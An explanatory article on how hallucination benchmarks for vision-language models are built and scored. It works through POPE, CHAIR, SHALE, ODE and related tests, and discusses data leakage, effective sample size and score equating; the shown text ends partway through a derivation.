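# Building hallucination benchmarks at scale: controllability, diversity and coverage

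## What hallucination benchmarks measure and how they are made

A hallucination benchmark is a set of test items that measures how often an AI model states things its input or the known facts do not support. Each item has an input, a question and a reference answer, and the score reflects how often the model's answers disagree with the references. Many benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Older papers call them large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) uses MLLM only for a wider class of models that also handle video and audio, but many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

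*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes these models as having three connected parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model produces the words, and a network between them translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align them using pictures with captions, then fine-tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images. The language model keeps the associations it learned from text. Because that text often mentions keyboards in offices, the model may mention a keyboard when the office in the photograph has none.

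### Faithfulness and factuality

A faithfulness hallucination is an answer that contradicts the input, while a factuality hallucination contradicts established knowledge about the world. For example, a model might be asked what is shown in a photograph of the Louvre in Paris, with the glass pyramid in its courtyard. Mentioning a row of camels in front of the pyramid would be a faithfulness hallucination. Identifying the place as the Egyptian pyramids, an example from *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), would be a factuality hallucination. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since a careful look at the glass would also raise doubts about Egypt. The distinction still matters for building a test, because a list of the objects in the picture is enough to mark the camels wrong, whereas marking the Egyptian pyramids wrong takes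 facts from outside the picture.

A faithfulness hallucination can misdescribe something in the image as well as invent an object. Chen and colleagues include apples described as peaches, a clock given the wrong shape, and an object on the left placed on the right. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) show a model a cricket photograph and ask whether the bat is under the batter's body. The model wrongly answers yes. Colour, count and spatial relation are perception aspects, or kinds of visual detail that a question can target.

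All 27 image-to-text benchmarks in the survey's main table test faithfulness, but only seven also test factuality. A published "hallucination rate" for a vision-language model therefore usually measures how well its answers match pictures, and often covers only the objects it names.

### How a score arises

Some benchmarks use discriminative tasks, in which the model chooses among given options, and others use generative tasks, in which it answers in its own words. The best-known example of each is old for the field and simple enough to work through by hand.

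POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is a discriminative benchmark. Li and colleagues built it on MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators have outlined objects from 80 categories and written captions. They took 500 photographs with more than three labelled objects each and used the template "Is there a … in the image?" to write six questions about each photograph, covering three objects that are present and three that are absent.

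Suppose the annotators have marked a person, a dining table, a chair and a cup, and one of the questions is "Is there a fork in the image?" There is no fork, so the reference answer is "no", and a model that replies "yes" has hallucinated one. If it gets the other five questions right, its accuracy on this photograph is 5/6. Three of its four "yes" answers are correct, so its precision is 3/4. It answered "yes" to all three questions about objects that were present, so its recall is 1. The main POPE score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.86. POPE calculates its published scores from all 3,000 questions together.

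An absent fork is a hard test when the picture shows a dining table, because the two so often appear together. POPE comes in three versions that differ only in how the absent objects are picked. The random version draws them at random, the popular version takes the objects most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. With the same photographs, InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, reached 88.7% accuracy on the random version and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its recall barely changed, so nearly all of the loss came from questions about absent objects, where the published figures imply that accuracy fell from about 84% to about 55%. A model's hallucination rate on MSCOCO therefore depends on how the absent objects are picked, even for a single kind of question.

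CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the generative counterpart, and five years older. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, let a model caption a picture and then check the objects it mentions. The metric has two forms:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

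In their opening example, a model produces the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains a hallucination. Another model's caption ends after "cell phone" and scores 0 on both metrics, where lower is better. Pooling the two captions would give a CHAIRi of 0.2, since one of the five objects mentioned is hallucinated, and a CHAIRs of 0.5.

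A rule-based program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words to object categories, such as "player" to "person". A special rule stops a hot dog from counting as a dog. The program then compares the result with the outlined objects and with the captions that people wrote for the same picture. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because people leave things out of captions, and because annotators outline only dining tables while caption writers also use "table" for coffee tables. Objects outside the 80 MSCOCO categories are not counted, so a model that wrongly described a violin in the woman's hand would get the same score.

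For answers that such rules cannot handle, many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the answer against the reference. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 mark each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear" and averaged three runs because the verdicts varied.

Recent papers still use both older designs. *SAVAA* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, reports CHAIR on 500 MSCOCO photographs with the prompt "Please describe the image in detail", and POPE scores averaged over MSCOCO and two other image collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds 9,000 similar questions about photographs from Pascal VOC, an even older collection with 20 object categories. Part of the appeal of these benchmarks is that new methods can be compared with earlier results.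 *PLANE* (2026) criticizes CHAIR for evaluating only objects, and the richer tests for relying on GPT-4 or ChatGPT as judges.

### Where the items come from

Benchmark builders write test items by hand, sample them from an existing dataset, or generate them. Many benchmarks combine these methods, for instance by having a language model write questions about existing photographs.

HallusionBench is the standard example of a hand-made benchmark. Human experts collected 165 images, including charts, maps, posters and optical illusions, and made another 181 by editing, for instance by flipping a picture or changing the characters in it, in order to change the right answer. They wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about the images. One question is whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. A model can answer this from memory, so an edited map tests whether it uses the image. Guan and colleagues give credit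 for a question pair only if the model is right on every version of the image. GPT-4V, the strongest of the 15 models they tried, did this for 31.42% of the pairs, and no other model reached 16%. Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) still report HallusionBench accuracy in *DreamRealm*, alongside a CHAIRs score.

*AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same University of Maryland group, is among the papers that criticize hand-made items as expensive and very slow to make. It also raises a concern that seems to me more serious for a reader of scores, which is that nobody knows whether a clever hand-made example shows a general failing or a rare corner case.

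People still write some items by hand. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) adds a human-written set in four languages, partly because most existing resources consist of English output from a few models.

Sampling from an existing dataset is much cheaper because the labels already exist. POPE needed no new annotation, since its "yes" questions are about objects outlined in an MSCOCO image and its "no" questions are about objects that have no outline there. By a count of the survey's table, 14 of the 27 image-to-text benchmarks draw at least partly on MSCOCO.

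That popularity also creates a risk of data leakage, the presence of test images, questions or answers in a model's training data. Many papers call this contamination. A model trained on a photograph may answer from memorized content instead of from the image, in which case its score overstates how well it will do on new photographs. Li and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data of the models they tested came mostly from MSCOCO, which they also used to build their test.

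*Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) looked for benchmark questions in public training sets. Among images from the MME benchmark that also appeared in the 100-million-item LAION set, the rate of text overlap was 96%. For SEEDBench and the smaller CC3M set, it was 35%. Such overlap gives models an opportunity to memorise benchmark material, but doesn't show whether a given model did. Tu, Hu and Sang (2024), in *ODE*, tested the effect more directly by comparing performance on MSCOCO photographs with performance on recent internet pictures of matching content. Performance was better on MSCOCO. Leakage could explain the gap, although the two sets of pictures may also differ in other ways.

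Hand-made benchmarks can also leak into training data once they are public. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj list HallusionBench among the fixed test sets that evaluators can check for contamination only after the fact, because the training data are web-scale and opaque.

Generating new images could avoid leakage, because an image made after a model was trained cannot be in its training data. The ODE procedure starts from a graph of objects and how often they occur together. A program picks two objects, gives them attributes, and passes a prompt such as "a black running dog and a yellow frisbee" to an image generator. An object detector then removes images in which it cannot find both objects with enough confidence, and templates turn the remaining images into questions. Tu and colleagues produced 808 images and 8,786 test pairs this way. AutoHallusion instead disrupts scenes, for example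 by pasting a cooking pot into an office. *SHALE* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also cites the cost of manual work and the risk of leakage as reasons to build a new benchmark.

Generated images may contain odd textures, malformed bodies or unlikely scenes, which may cause errors that a model would not make on images from users. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies hallucinations that synthetic images induce. Tu and colleagues, however, found only a minimal difference between their generated images and the recent internet ones. This is reassuring for simple scenes with two main objects, but it leaves the question open for crowded kitchens or X-rays.

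### Four properties and a target population

Builders of generated benchmarks tend to claim scalability, controllability, diversity and coverage, but these terms need definitions before anyone can check the claims. Scalability is the ability to add informative items, new categories or fresh versions at low extra cost. Controllability is the ability to set one property of an item, leave the others unchanged and know that the reference answer is right. Diversity is how many kinds of item a dataset contains, how evenly it represents them and how much they differ. Coverage is the share of situations in a stated target population that the benchmark samples at least once.

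The target population is the set of situations in which people will use the model and about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. For an app that describes photographs to blind users, it might be every picture those users take and every question they ask about it. An evaluator can measure a dataset's diversity from the dataset alone, but measuring its coverage also requires information about the target population, because coverage is the fraction of that population the dataset represents.

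A benchmark's coverage depends on what the evaluator wants to test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a situation is one object category combined with one perception aspect, and POPE's questions reach all 80 MSCOCO categories. If an evaluator cares only whether a model can tell if those 80 kinds of object are present, there are 80 situations and POPE covers them all. If the evaluator also cares about colour, number and position, there are 320 situations, and the same questions cover a quarter of them. For a hospital that wants to know about chest X-rays, the same questions cover nothing.

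A claim that a benchmark has "broad coverage" can't be judged true or false until someone names the population it should cover, and neither can a complaint that its coverage is too narrow. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that fixed benchmarks miss the long tail of real-world hallucinations, the many cases that are individually rare. They may well be right, but checking this for a particular benchmark requires a list of the situations that count as real use. CHAIR did not come with such a list, and Rohrbach and colleagues kept to the 80 MSCOCO categories because labels were available for them and the restriction made the analysis easier.

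## What it means for a benchmark to be scalable

CHAIR and POPE cover only 80 kinds of object because they depend on human labels. Generated benchmarks create each picture from a prompt that also serves as its label, so a new item takes some computing time instead of an annotator's attention. This is the main reason builders call these benchmarks scalable.

*HaloQuest*, by Wang, Bingham and colleagues, was an early benchmark to use synthetic images, and it involved more human work. It combined photographs with pictures from public galleries of the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Crowdworkers and language models then wrote questions that invite hallucination, such as whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he wears none. The dataset has 7,748 entries about 3,157 images, and 4,546 entries use synthetic pictures. Only 608 entries are for testing, and the rest are for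 training. People chose the pictures, wrote many of the questions and checked the others, so each new entry still required paid work.

Synthetic pictures are useful in a benchmark only if they measure roughly what photographs measure. The evidence for this from HaloQuest is fairly good. Across models, accuracy on synthetic pictures had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on photographs. Three models scored far above the other 13, which inflates the correlation, but the published scores still give about 0.92 without them. The accuracy scores themselves agree less well. One version of the model BLIP2 got 24.8% right on synthetic pictures and 14.3% on photographs. The questions also differed, so the pictures may not be the whole cause, but a benchmark that ranks models well doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of how often each one hallucinates.

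### From a template to a scored item

SHALE uses a program instead of people to write the individual questions. Yan and colleagues start with lists of entities, attributes and relations, some written by hand and others taken from the labels of existing datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also wrote templates for 12 perception aspects: entity type, existence, count, colour, shape, orientation, posture, facial expression, text in the scene, size relations, spatial relations and interactions. The program fills these templates with random items from the lists.

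One template has slots for an entity, an attribute, a relation and a second entity. Filling them with "toy bear", "brown", "in front of" and "television" produces the prompt "A toy bear in brown in front of a television". Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates an image from the prompt, and automatic filters flag images that don't seem to match their prompts. Because the prompt specifies the colour, a program can write a question about it without analysing the image. The program fills a second template to get "What is the color of the teddy bear in the image?" and stores "Brown" as the reference answer.

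The same content can become four kinds of item. For a multiple-choice question, the program adds three wrong colours from the pool and shuffles the options. The same question without the options is a free-form item. A yes/no template produces questions such as "Is the teddy bear brown in the image?", and a captioning item consists only of the instruction to describe the image. To score the discriminative items, the program extracts the option the model chose and compares it with the stored answer. For generative items, an LLM judge decides whether each response contains a hallucination, and the score is the share of responses without one.

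The growth comes from multiplication. Suppose, for illustration, that the pools held 100 entities, 10 colours and 5 relations. The bear template would then produce 100 × 10 × 5 × 99 = 495,000 different prompts. Adding one word, an eleventh colour, would produce 49,500 more.

The factual branch covers six domains: sports, politics, entertainment, religion, culture and geography. For each named entity in a domain, Yan and colleagues retrieve the opening summary of its Wikipedia article through DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They extract factual claims from the summary and make a false version of each by changing a key detail. For example, "the Louvre is a museum in Paris" might become "the Louvre is a museum in Lyon". The image generator draws the entity, and the model being tested must decide whether a claim about the pictured entity is true, or pick the true claim from several.

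A model can fail such an item because it doesn't recognise the building or because it doesn't know the fact. The reference answer also depends on more steps than the answer to a question about the bear's colour. The Wikipedia summary has to be right, the extracted claim has to match it, and the altered claim has to be false. Changing "a museum in Paris" to "a museum in France", for example, would leave the claim true.

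### What grows when a benchmark grows

SHALE has over 30,000 image-instruction pairs, including versions with deliberately disturbed pictures or misleading wording. *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, is about twenty times as large. Its pictures combine a subject, an attribute, a background and one of 51 artistic styles, such as a white kettle on a lawn in the style of a phone photograph. The researchers can then ask a model to name the object, say whether the kettle is yellow, and describe the picture.

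A benchmark can scale in at least four ways: it can add items, add distinct content, cover more categories, or produce fresh versions on demand. It can scale well in one of these ways and poorly in another.

Dysca has 617,000 items, but only 289,000 distinct images, 162,000 distinct questions and 31,000 distinct answers. On average, each image appears in about two items, each question in nearly four and each answer in about twenty. Repetition isn't always a fault, since "What is the animal in the image?" is a new problem whenever the animal changes. But only 156,000 of the items, about a quarter, use unaltered images. The others test models under image corruption, misleading text or adversarial noise, which is useful for studying robustness but adds few new objects or scenes.

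| Benchmark | Items | Distinct images | Items per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | 3,000 | 500 | 6.0 |
| HaloQuest | 7,748 | 3,157 | 2.5 |
| ODE | 8,786 | 808 | 10.9 |
| Dysca | 617,000 | 289,000 | 2.1 |

ODE has more items than HaloQuest but about a quarter as many pictures. Tu and colleagues report that its 808 pictures come from only 40 combinations of concepts, so each combination has about 20 pictures.

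A large total can also hide small categories, as SHALE's published scores suggest. All 21 models' sports scores match multiples of 1/32 (0.781 is 25/32 and 0.813 is 26/32, for example). Their politics scores all match multiples of 1/144, and their culture scores multiples of 1/112. The simplest explanation is that, on undisturbed pictures, these domains have 32, 144 and 112 items. If so, the best model in sports, DeepSeek-VL2, leads four others by a single answer. Yan and colleagues conclude that the top models have particular trouble with facts about sports and politics. That may be true, but a sports score of 78% from 32 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing 21 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answered the same questions.

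Adding a category is harder than adding an item because someone has to write the template and collect the elements, and the image generator must be able to draw the result. Zhang and colleagues describe new subtasks as easy to add, which seems right for another animal or another style. But for pictures containing readable text, they needed a different image generator and a separate text-recognition program to check its output, and SHALE also needed a text-recognition tool for this check. A category such as "what the person on the left is about to do" might be too difficult for both the generator and the checker.

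Zhang and colleagues also say that their method can generate unlimited data. It can produce any number of different images, because an image generator will draw a slightly different white kettle every time. But the pools are finite, so the millionth picture combines the same elements as the first thousand. New content requires someone to extend the pools or the templates.

### How much information related items carry

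Ten questions about one picture usually give an evaluator less information than one question about each of ten pictures. If a model mistakes a frisbee for a plate, that one error may make it fail the questions about whether there is a frisbee, how many there are and what the dog is chasing. Effective sample size measures this overlap as the number of independent items that would give the same precision as a larger set of related ones.

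Suppose a benchmark has n items, with m items about each image. Each item's score has variance σ², and the scores of two items about the same image have correlation ρ. Items about different images are independent. The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ². Each item also shares its image with m − 1 others, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Therefore:

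variance of the average = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

An average of N independent items has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is n, the number of items, when ρ = 0. It falls to n/m, the number of pictures, when ρ = 1, because a second question about the same picture then adds no information.

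ODE has 8,786 items, about 10.9 per image. If the correlation ρ between results on the same image is 0.3, the effective sample size is 8,786 / (1 + 9.9 × 0.3), or about 2,200. For a model with 70% accuracy, this doubles the standard error from about 0.5 to about 1 percentage point. Two models 1.5 points apart might look clearly different if the items are treated as independent, but not after this correction.

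The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but results from text-only tests make it plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. The squared ratio of the two errors corresponds to the denominator in the formula above, so his figures imply rough values of ρ:

- DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.54.
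- MGSM has 250 maths problems in ten language versions each. The ratio was 1.88, which implies about 0.28.
- RACE-H has 3,498 reading questions about 1,045 passages. The ratio was 1.10, which implies about 0.09.

Image benchmarks could fall outside this range. In a balanced set of yes/no questions, a model that answers "yes" too readily gets the present objects right and the absent ones wrong. Its errors on a picture then partly offset each other, and ρ may be close to zero or negative. With clustered standard errors, the evaluator doesn't have to guess ρ, because the dependence is estimated from the scores. For every pair of items about the same picture, the evaluator multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds up the products. If items about a picture tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

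The formula also shows that a builder should add pictures rather than more questions about the same pictures. Doubling the number of questions about ODE's 808 pictures would raise the effective sample size only from about 2,200 to about 2,400, still assuming a ρ of 0.3. Doubling the number of pictures, with the same number of questions about each, would raise it to about 4,400. The effective sample size for the original pictures cannot exceed 808/0.3, or about 2,700, however many questions the builder writes.

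Even this estimate may be too high, because pictures from the same combination of concepts are also related. If any two items from one combination had a correlation of just 0.05, with no additional correlation between items that share a picture, the effective sample size would be about 740. Such a small correlation has a large effect because each of the 40 combinations has about 220 items.

These statistical methods aren't new, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for them, finds that evaluators still mostly publish scores without error bars. The library also handles paired comparisons, which Miller recommends whenever two models answer the same questions. The evaluator calculates the difference between the models on each question, then the error of the average difference. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so part of the noise cancels. If two models'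 scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. A set of 2,200 effective items can therefore compare two models quite well, even if it measures each model's score less precisely.

More items cannot remove a systematic error, one that pushes scores in the same direction across the benchmark. Imagine a model that answers correctly on 75% of users' pictures but would score 80% on an endless supply of generated ones, because generated scenes are simpler. With 2,200 independent items, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78.3% to 81.7%. With 220,000 items, it would run from about 79.8% to 80.2%. Both intervals miss the truth, and the larger benchmark gives more confidence in the wrong number. In general:

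expected squared error = bias² + σ²/N

Adding items to a benchmark reduces only its sampling error. With hundreds of thousands of items, Dysca probably has very little sampling error in its overall score, so the remaining doubt is whether it has the right kind of pictures and correct answers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in SHALE, where pictures from predefined templates may not capture the complexity of real scenes. Another 30,000 prompts from the same templates would not reduce that problem.

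### Whether generation prevents leakage

Builders also generate images to avoid data leakage. The usual check for leakage is a blind test, in which a model gets the questions without the images. If it still does much better than guessing, either the wording reveals the answers or the model has learned them elsewhere.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the benchmark MMStar, gives examples of questions that need no picture, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the language model GeminiPro got 42.9% right without seeing any images, compared with 22.1% for guessing.

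The paper defines two measures that build on the blind test. Let S_v be a vision-language model's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the language model inside it before any training on images. Then:

- multimodal gain = S_v − S_wv
- multimodal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

On MMMU, the language model underlying Sphinx-X-MoE scored 25.7%. After multimodal training, the full model scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. Images therefore added only 1.2 points (the gain), while multimodal training added 17.9 points to the text-only score (the leakage). One plausible explanation for the leakage is that the model was exposed to the test questions during that training.

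On SEED, a general image benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1% without images, far below the 24.3% expected from guessing, presumably because it often refused to answer. GPT-4V, the vision-language model built on it, scored 28.4% without images. The formula subtracts the first score from the second to give a leakage of 18.3 points, but most of that difference could come from GPT-4V guessing more often. The measure can also miss leakage that affects the underlying language model, because memorised questions then raise both scores.

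SHALE does well on the blind test. Without images, the 21 models tested on it averaged 40.0%, close to the 38.1% expected from random guessing, with scores from 30.8% to 45.2%. Yan and colleagues also measured gain and leakage for two sizes of the model LLaVA-1.5 on SHALE and three other benchmarks. AMBER and POPE are also hallucination benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gain, 7B model | Leakage, 7B model | Gain, 13B model | Leakage, 13B model |
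|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHALE | 41.25 | 0.00 | 43.79 | 0.25 |
| POPE | 28.43 | 0.00 | 31.17 | 1.10 |
| AMBER | 4.03 | 6.20 | 10.63 | 6.83 |
| SEED | 28.1 | 4.9 | 31.1 | 10.7 |

Yan and colleagues take the results as evidence that SHALE reduces the risk of leakage. But POPE's leakage is also 0.00 for the smaller model, even though models have probably seen its MSCOCO photographs in training. So the leakage measure can't show that SHALE's pictures are new to the models.

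Both scores in the leakage measure come from blind tests, in which the model sees no images, so the measure can only detect what a model has learned about the text. Without its photograph, "Is there a fork in the image?" could belong to hundreds of different items, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no", so a model that had memorised the right photograph would have no way to use that memory. With balanced template questions, blind scores should be close to chance, whether or not the images have leaked. The blind test does show that a model can't get far on SHALE from the wording alone.

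Part of SHALE's higher gain over POPE comes from its question format. Guessing gets half of POPE's balanced yes/no questions right, so a model can score at most about 50 points above guessing. SHALE mixes yes/no questions with four-option ones, which raises that maximum to about 62 points.

The better argument for SHALE is that its images are new, so models trained before they were made can't have seen them. Synthetic images don't have this advantage if they are already in circulation. Wang and colleagues chose HaloQuest's synthetic images from galleries partly for their high view counts, so those images were already popular on the web before they were used for testing.

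Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, make a related distinction between contamination of a single medium and contamination across text and images. They tested twelve models on five benchmarks and found significant contamination, particularly in proprietary models and older benchmarks. Some of it came from the language model's original training, before it had processed any images. New images alone won't remove that kind, which matters for SHALE's factual branch because its claims come from Wikipedia, which language models commonly train on. This is acceptable in a test of factual knowledge, which aims to find out what the model has learned, but the branch can't be called unseen in the way a new picture of a brown bear can.

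Rewriting the questions of an old benchmark is an alternative that takes less work, but it only partly solves the leakage problem. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* applied four rewriting strategies to existing questions and measured how much text still overlapped with the LAION training set. For MME, the overlap rate fell from 96% to between 55% and 85%, depending on the strategy. The paper describes the problem as successfully relieved, which seems too strong when the rate is still above one half.

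### Fresh versions and comparable scores

SHALE and Dysca are both public, so developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. A builder can reduce this risk by releasing new versions, which now costs very little. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refreshes an existing image benchmark in one to two hours for about $30. Its version has 5,900 new items, or about half a cent each if one update produces the full set.

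The new items use recent photographs instead of generated ones. For each task, a vision-language model extracts recurring visual patterns from the old items, and the system searches for new images that fit them. Its keyword search accepts only images uploaded within the past year. For each image, models write a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer with software tools. The system runs the plan and keeps the item only if the result matches the answer. In a manual check, 96.06% of the answers were correct.

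Scores from different dates are hard to compare. If one model scored 80% on last year's version and another scores 76% on this year's, the second model may be worse or the new questions may be harder. Liu and colleagues tested six models on both versions. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.89 across versions, so the overall ranking was fairly stable, though six models is a small sample. For individual tasks the correlation was only 0.52, so the old scores account for about 27% of the variation in the new ones. A developer could reasonably use the refreshed benchmark to follow overall progress, but should be careful about concluding that a model has improved at individual tasks such as reading text or comparing objects.

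In a more worrying example, Tu and colleagues generated one version of part of the ODE benchmark with FLUX.1-dev and another with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. On questions about whether objects were present, CogVLM's accuracy rose from 41.4% on the FLUX version to 92.8% on the Stable Diffusion version, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from 51.3% to 94.3%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 67.1% to 66.7%, but it fell from first of five models to fourth. They attribute the differences to how well models understand various concepts, but because the image generator also changed, it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the models' understanding.

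Exam boards have a similar problem when one year's test is harder than the last. They use equating, which converts scores on different versions of a test to a common scale. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) applies one equating method to several years of test sessions. There, a score of 80 converts to about 81 in one case and about 72 in another, so the adjustment can be far larger than the gaps between leading AI models.

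Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *LiveXiv*, brought a method from the same tradition to image benchmarks. They generate questions about figures and tables in new scientific papers, and use a blind test as a filter, which removed about 30% of the questions. They then face the expense of testing every old model on every new version. To avoid it, they use the Rasch model, in which each AI model has a skill θ and each question has a difficulty β:

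probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Suppose the old questions all have difficulty 0. A model with a skill of 1 gets 73% of them right, and one with a skill of 0 gets 50%. The evaluator retests only the stronger model on a new version, where it gets 50%. Its skill hasn't changed, so the new questions must have a difficulty of 1. The evaluator can then estimate that the weaker model would get about 27% on the new version, without testing it. A newly released model that scores 50% on the new version has a skill of 1, equivalent to 73% on the old one. With this approach, Shabtay and colleagues cut the number of evaluations by at least 75%.

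Models that have answered both versions provide the link between them. This is easier in AI evaluation than in school examinations, because a model with fixed, downloadable weights can take every version without learning anything in between. Exam boards often have to repeat some questions across versions instead, and in AI evaluation the repeated questions could leak.

Recent papers apply the same idea on a larger scale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts 733 model versions on one capability scale. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has scores on 17 benchmarks spanning 2024 to 2026, so it helps connect the older tests with the newer ones. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a curve relating each benchmark's scores to a shared measure of ability.

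These methods assume that better models do better on every version, apart from noise. The curves in *Balance of Benchmarks* can only rise with ability, so they imply a single ranking of models for all benchmarks. The paper adds an optional correction for models that depart from this ranking on particular tasks. Equating could have put the two ODE versions on one scale if they had differed only in difficulty. But the leader dropped to fourth place and another model gained 51 points, so the two versions measure different things, and it is more honest to report them as separate tests.

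Refreshed benchmarks also have to become harder as models improve. In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about a model's skill is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so one item at 50% gives as much information as about five at 95%. The best model in the SHALE study got 94.7% of the discriminative items right on undisturbed pictures. For models at that level or above, another 30,000 items of the same kind would add much less information than 30,000 items they had an even chance of getting right. Harder items would add more information but change the scale, so the builder would need to retest some older models along with the new ones.

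## What it means for a benchmark to be controllable

A builder who wants harder items needs to know what makes an item hard. One way to find out is to change a single property, such as how often two objects appear together, and see how the scores respond. This works only if the benchmark is controllable, which requires three things:

- The requested property appears in the item. An image generator asked for a dog and a frisbee may draw only the dog. The benchmark would then count a correct "no" to the frisbee question as an error.
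- Nothing else changes with it. When Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, removed objects from photographs, their software sometimes left shadows or fragments behind. If a cat's tail is still on the sofa, a model has some reason to say that there is a cat.
- The reference answer is right. For its "no" questions, ODE picks objects that often accompany those in the picture. But a generator may draw grass under the dog although the prompt never mentioned any, and the right answer about grass would then be "yes".

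### How ODE chooses its objects

ODE controls which two objects appear together in an image. Tu and colleagues start with a graph whose nodes are object concepts from existing datasets, either entities such as a frisbee or environments such as grass. The weight W_ij measures how often concepts i and j occur together, and an edge joins them if the weight is above zero. ODE uses separate questions to test attributes, which describe an object's state, number or action.

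Four rules choose the pairs. Here argmax and argmin mean the pair with the largest and the smallest value:

- standard: (i, j) = argmax W_ij
- long-tail: (i, j) = argmin W_ij, among pairs with W_ij > 0
- random: (i, j) drawn at random from all pairs
- fictional: (i, j) drawn at random from pairs with W_ij = 0

Suppose the source data show a dog with a frisbee 200 times, with an umbrella three times, and never with a toaster. Dog and frisbee would be a standard pair, dog and umbrella a long-tail pair, and dog and toaster a fictional one. The random rule could produce any of them.

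Tu and colleagues tested eight models under each rule, with these average scores (lower is better for CHAIR):

| Rule | Accuracy on objects (%) | Accuracy on attributes (%) | CHAIR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 65.1 | 64.9 | 46.2 |
| Long-tail | 56.7 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| Random | 66.3 | 64.2 | 47.5 |
| Fictional | 65.3 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

The first version of the paper listed the rules in order of increasing difficulty, with fictional pairs last, but results on the object questions don't follow that order. Fictional pairs were no harder than standard ones on average, while all eight models did worse on long-tail pairs. Fictional pairs were hardest only for attributes. The averages also obscure differences between models. CogVLM's accuracy on objects fell from 50.7% on standard pairs to 39.5% on fictional ones, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 69.5% to 72.5%.

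The rules change the objects as well as the combinations, so a difference in scores between rules doesn't establish that rarely seen combinations cause hallucinations. If the 40 pairs are evenly split, each rule has only ten, and the long-tail pairs may contain objects that are harder to recognise. Using the same objects under every rule would isolate the effect of the pairing. For example, a builder could recombine the standard pairs dog–frisbee and car–road as dog–road and car–frisbee.

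### One benchmark, two image generators

ODE's results differ most between its FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.5 evaluations, as with CogVLM's rise of 51 points. Both evaluations are supposed to use long-tail pairs. The published comparison gives MiniGPT-4 a FLUX score of 67.1%, but the detailed results show this is its score on fictional pairs. Its long-tail score is 63.4%, still the highest of the five.

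Tu and colleagues attribute such changes to uneven understanding of concepts, but this could produce them only if the concepts differed between the two evaluations, and they may well have. The paper's update procedure introduces new object pairs, and the Stable Diffusion scores are identical to the long-tail scores in the paper's first version. That version used plainer prompts ("a picture of A and B"), included anime-style images and asked roughly two questions per image instead of eleven. So the pairs, prompts and questions may all have changed along with the generator.

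The mix of questions certainly seems to have changed, as the published figures allow a reader to work out. ODE calculates precision and recall for the answer "no". Let q be the share of questions about absent objects, R the recall and P the precision. A model makes two kinds of error. It says "yes" to a share q(1 − R) of all questions when the object is absent, and "no" to a share qR(1/P − 1) when the object is present. Therefore:

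accuracy = 1 − q(1 − R) − qR(1/P − 1)

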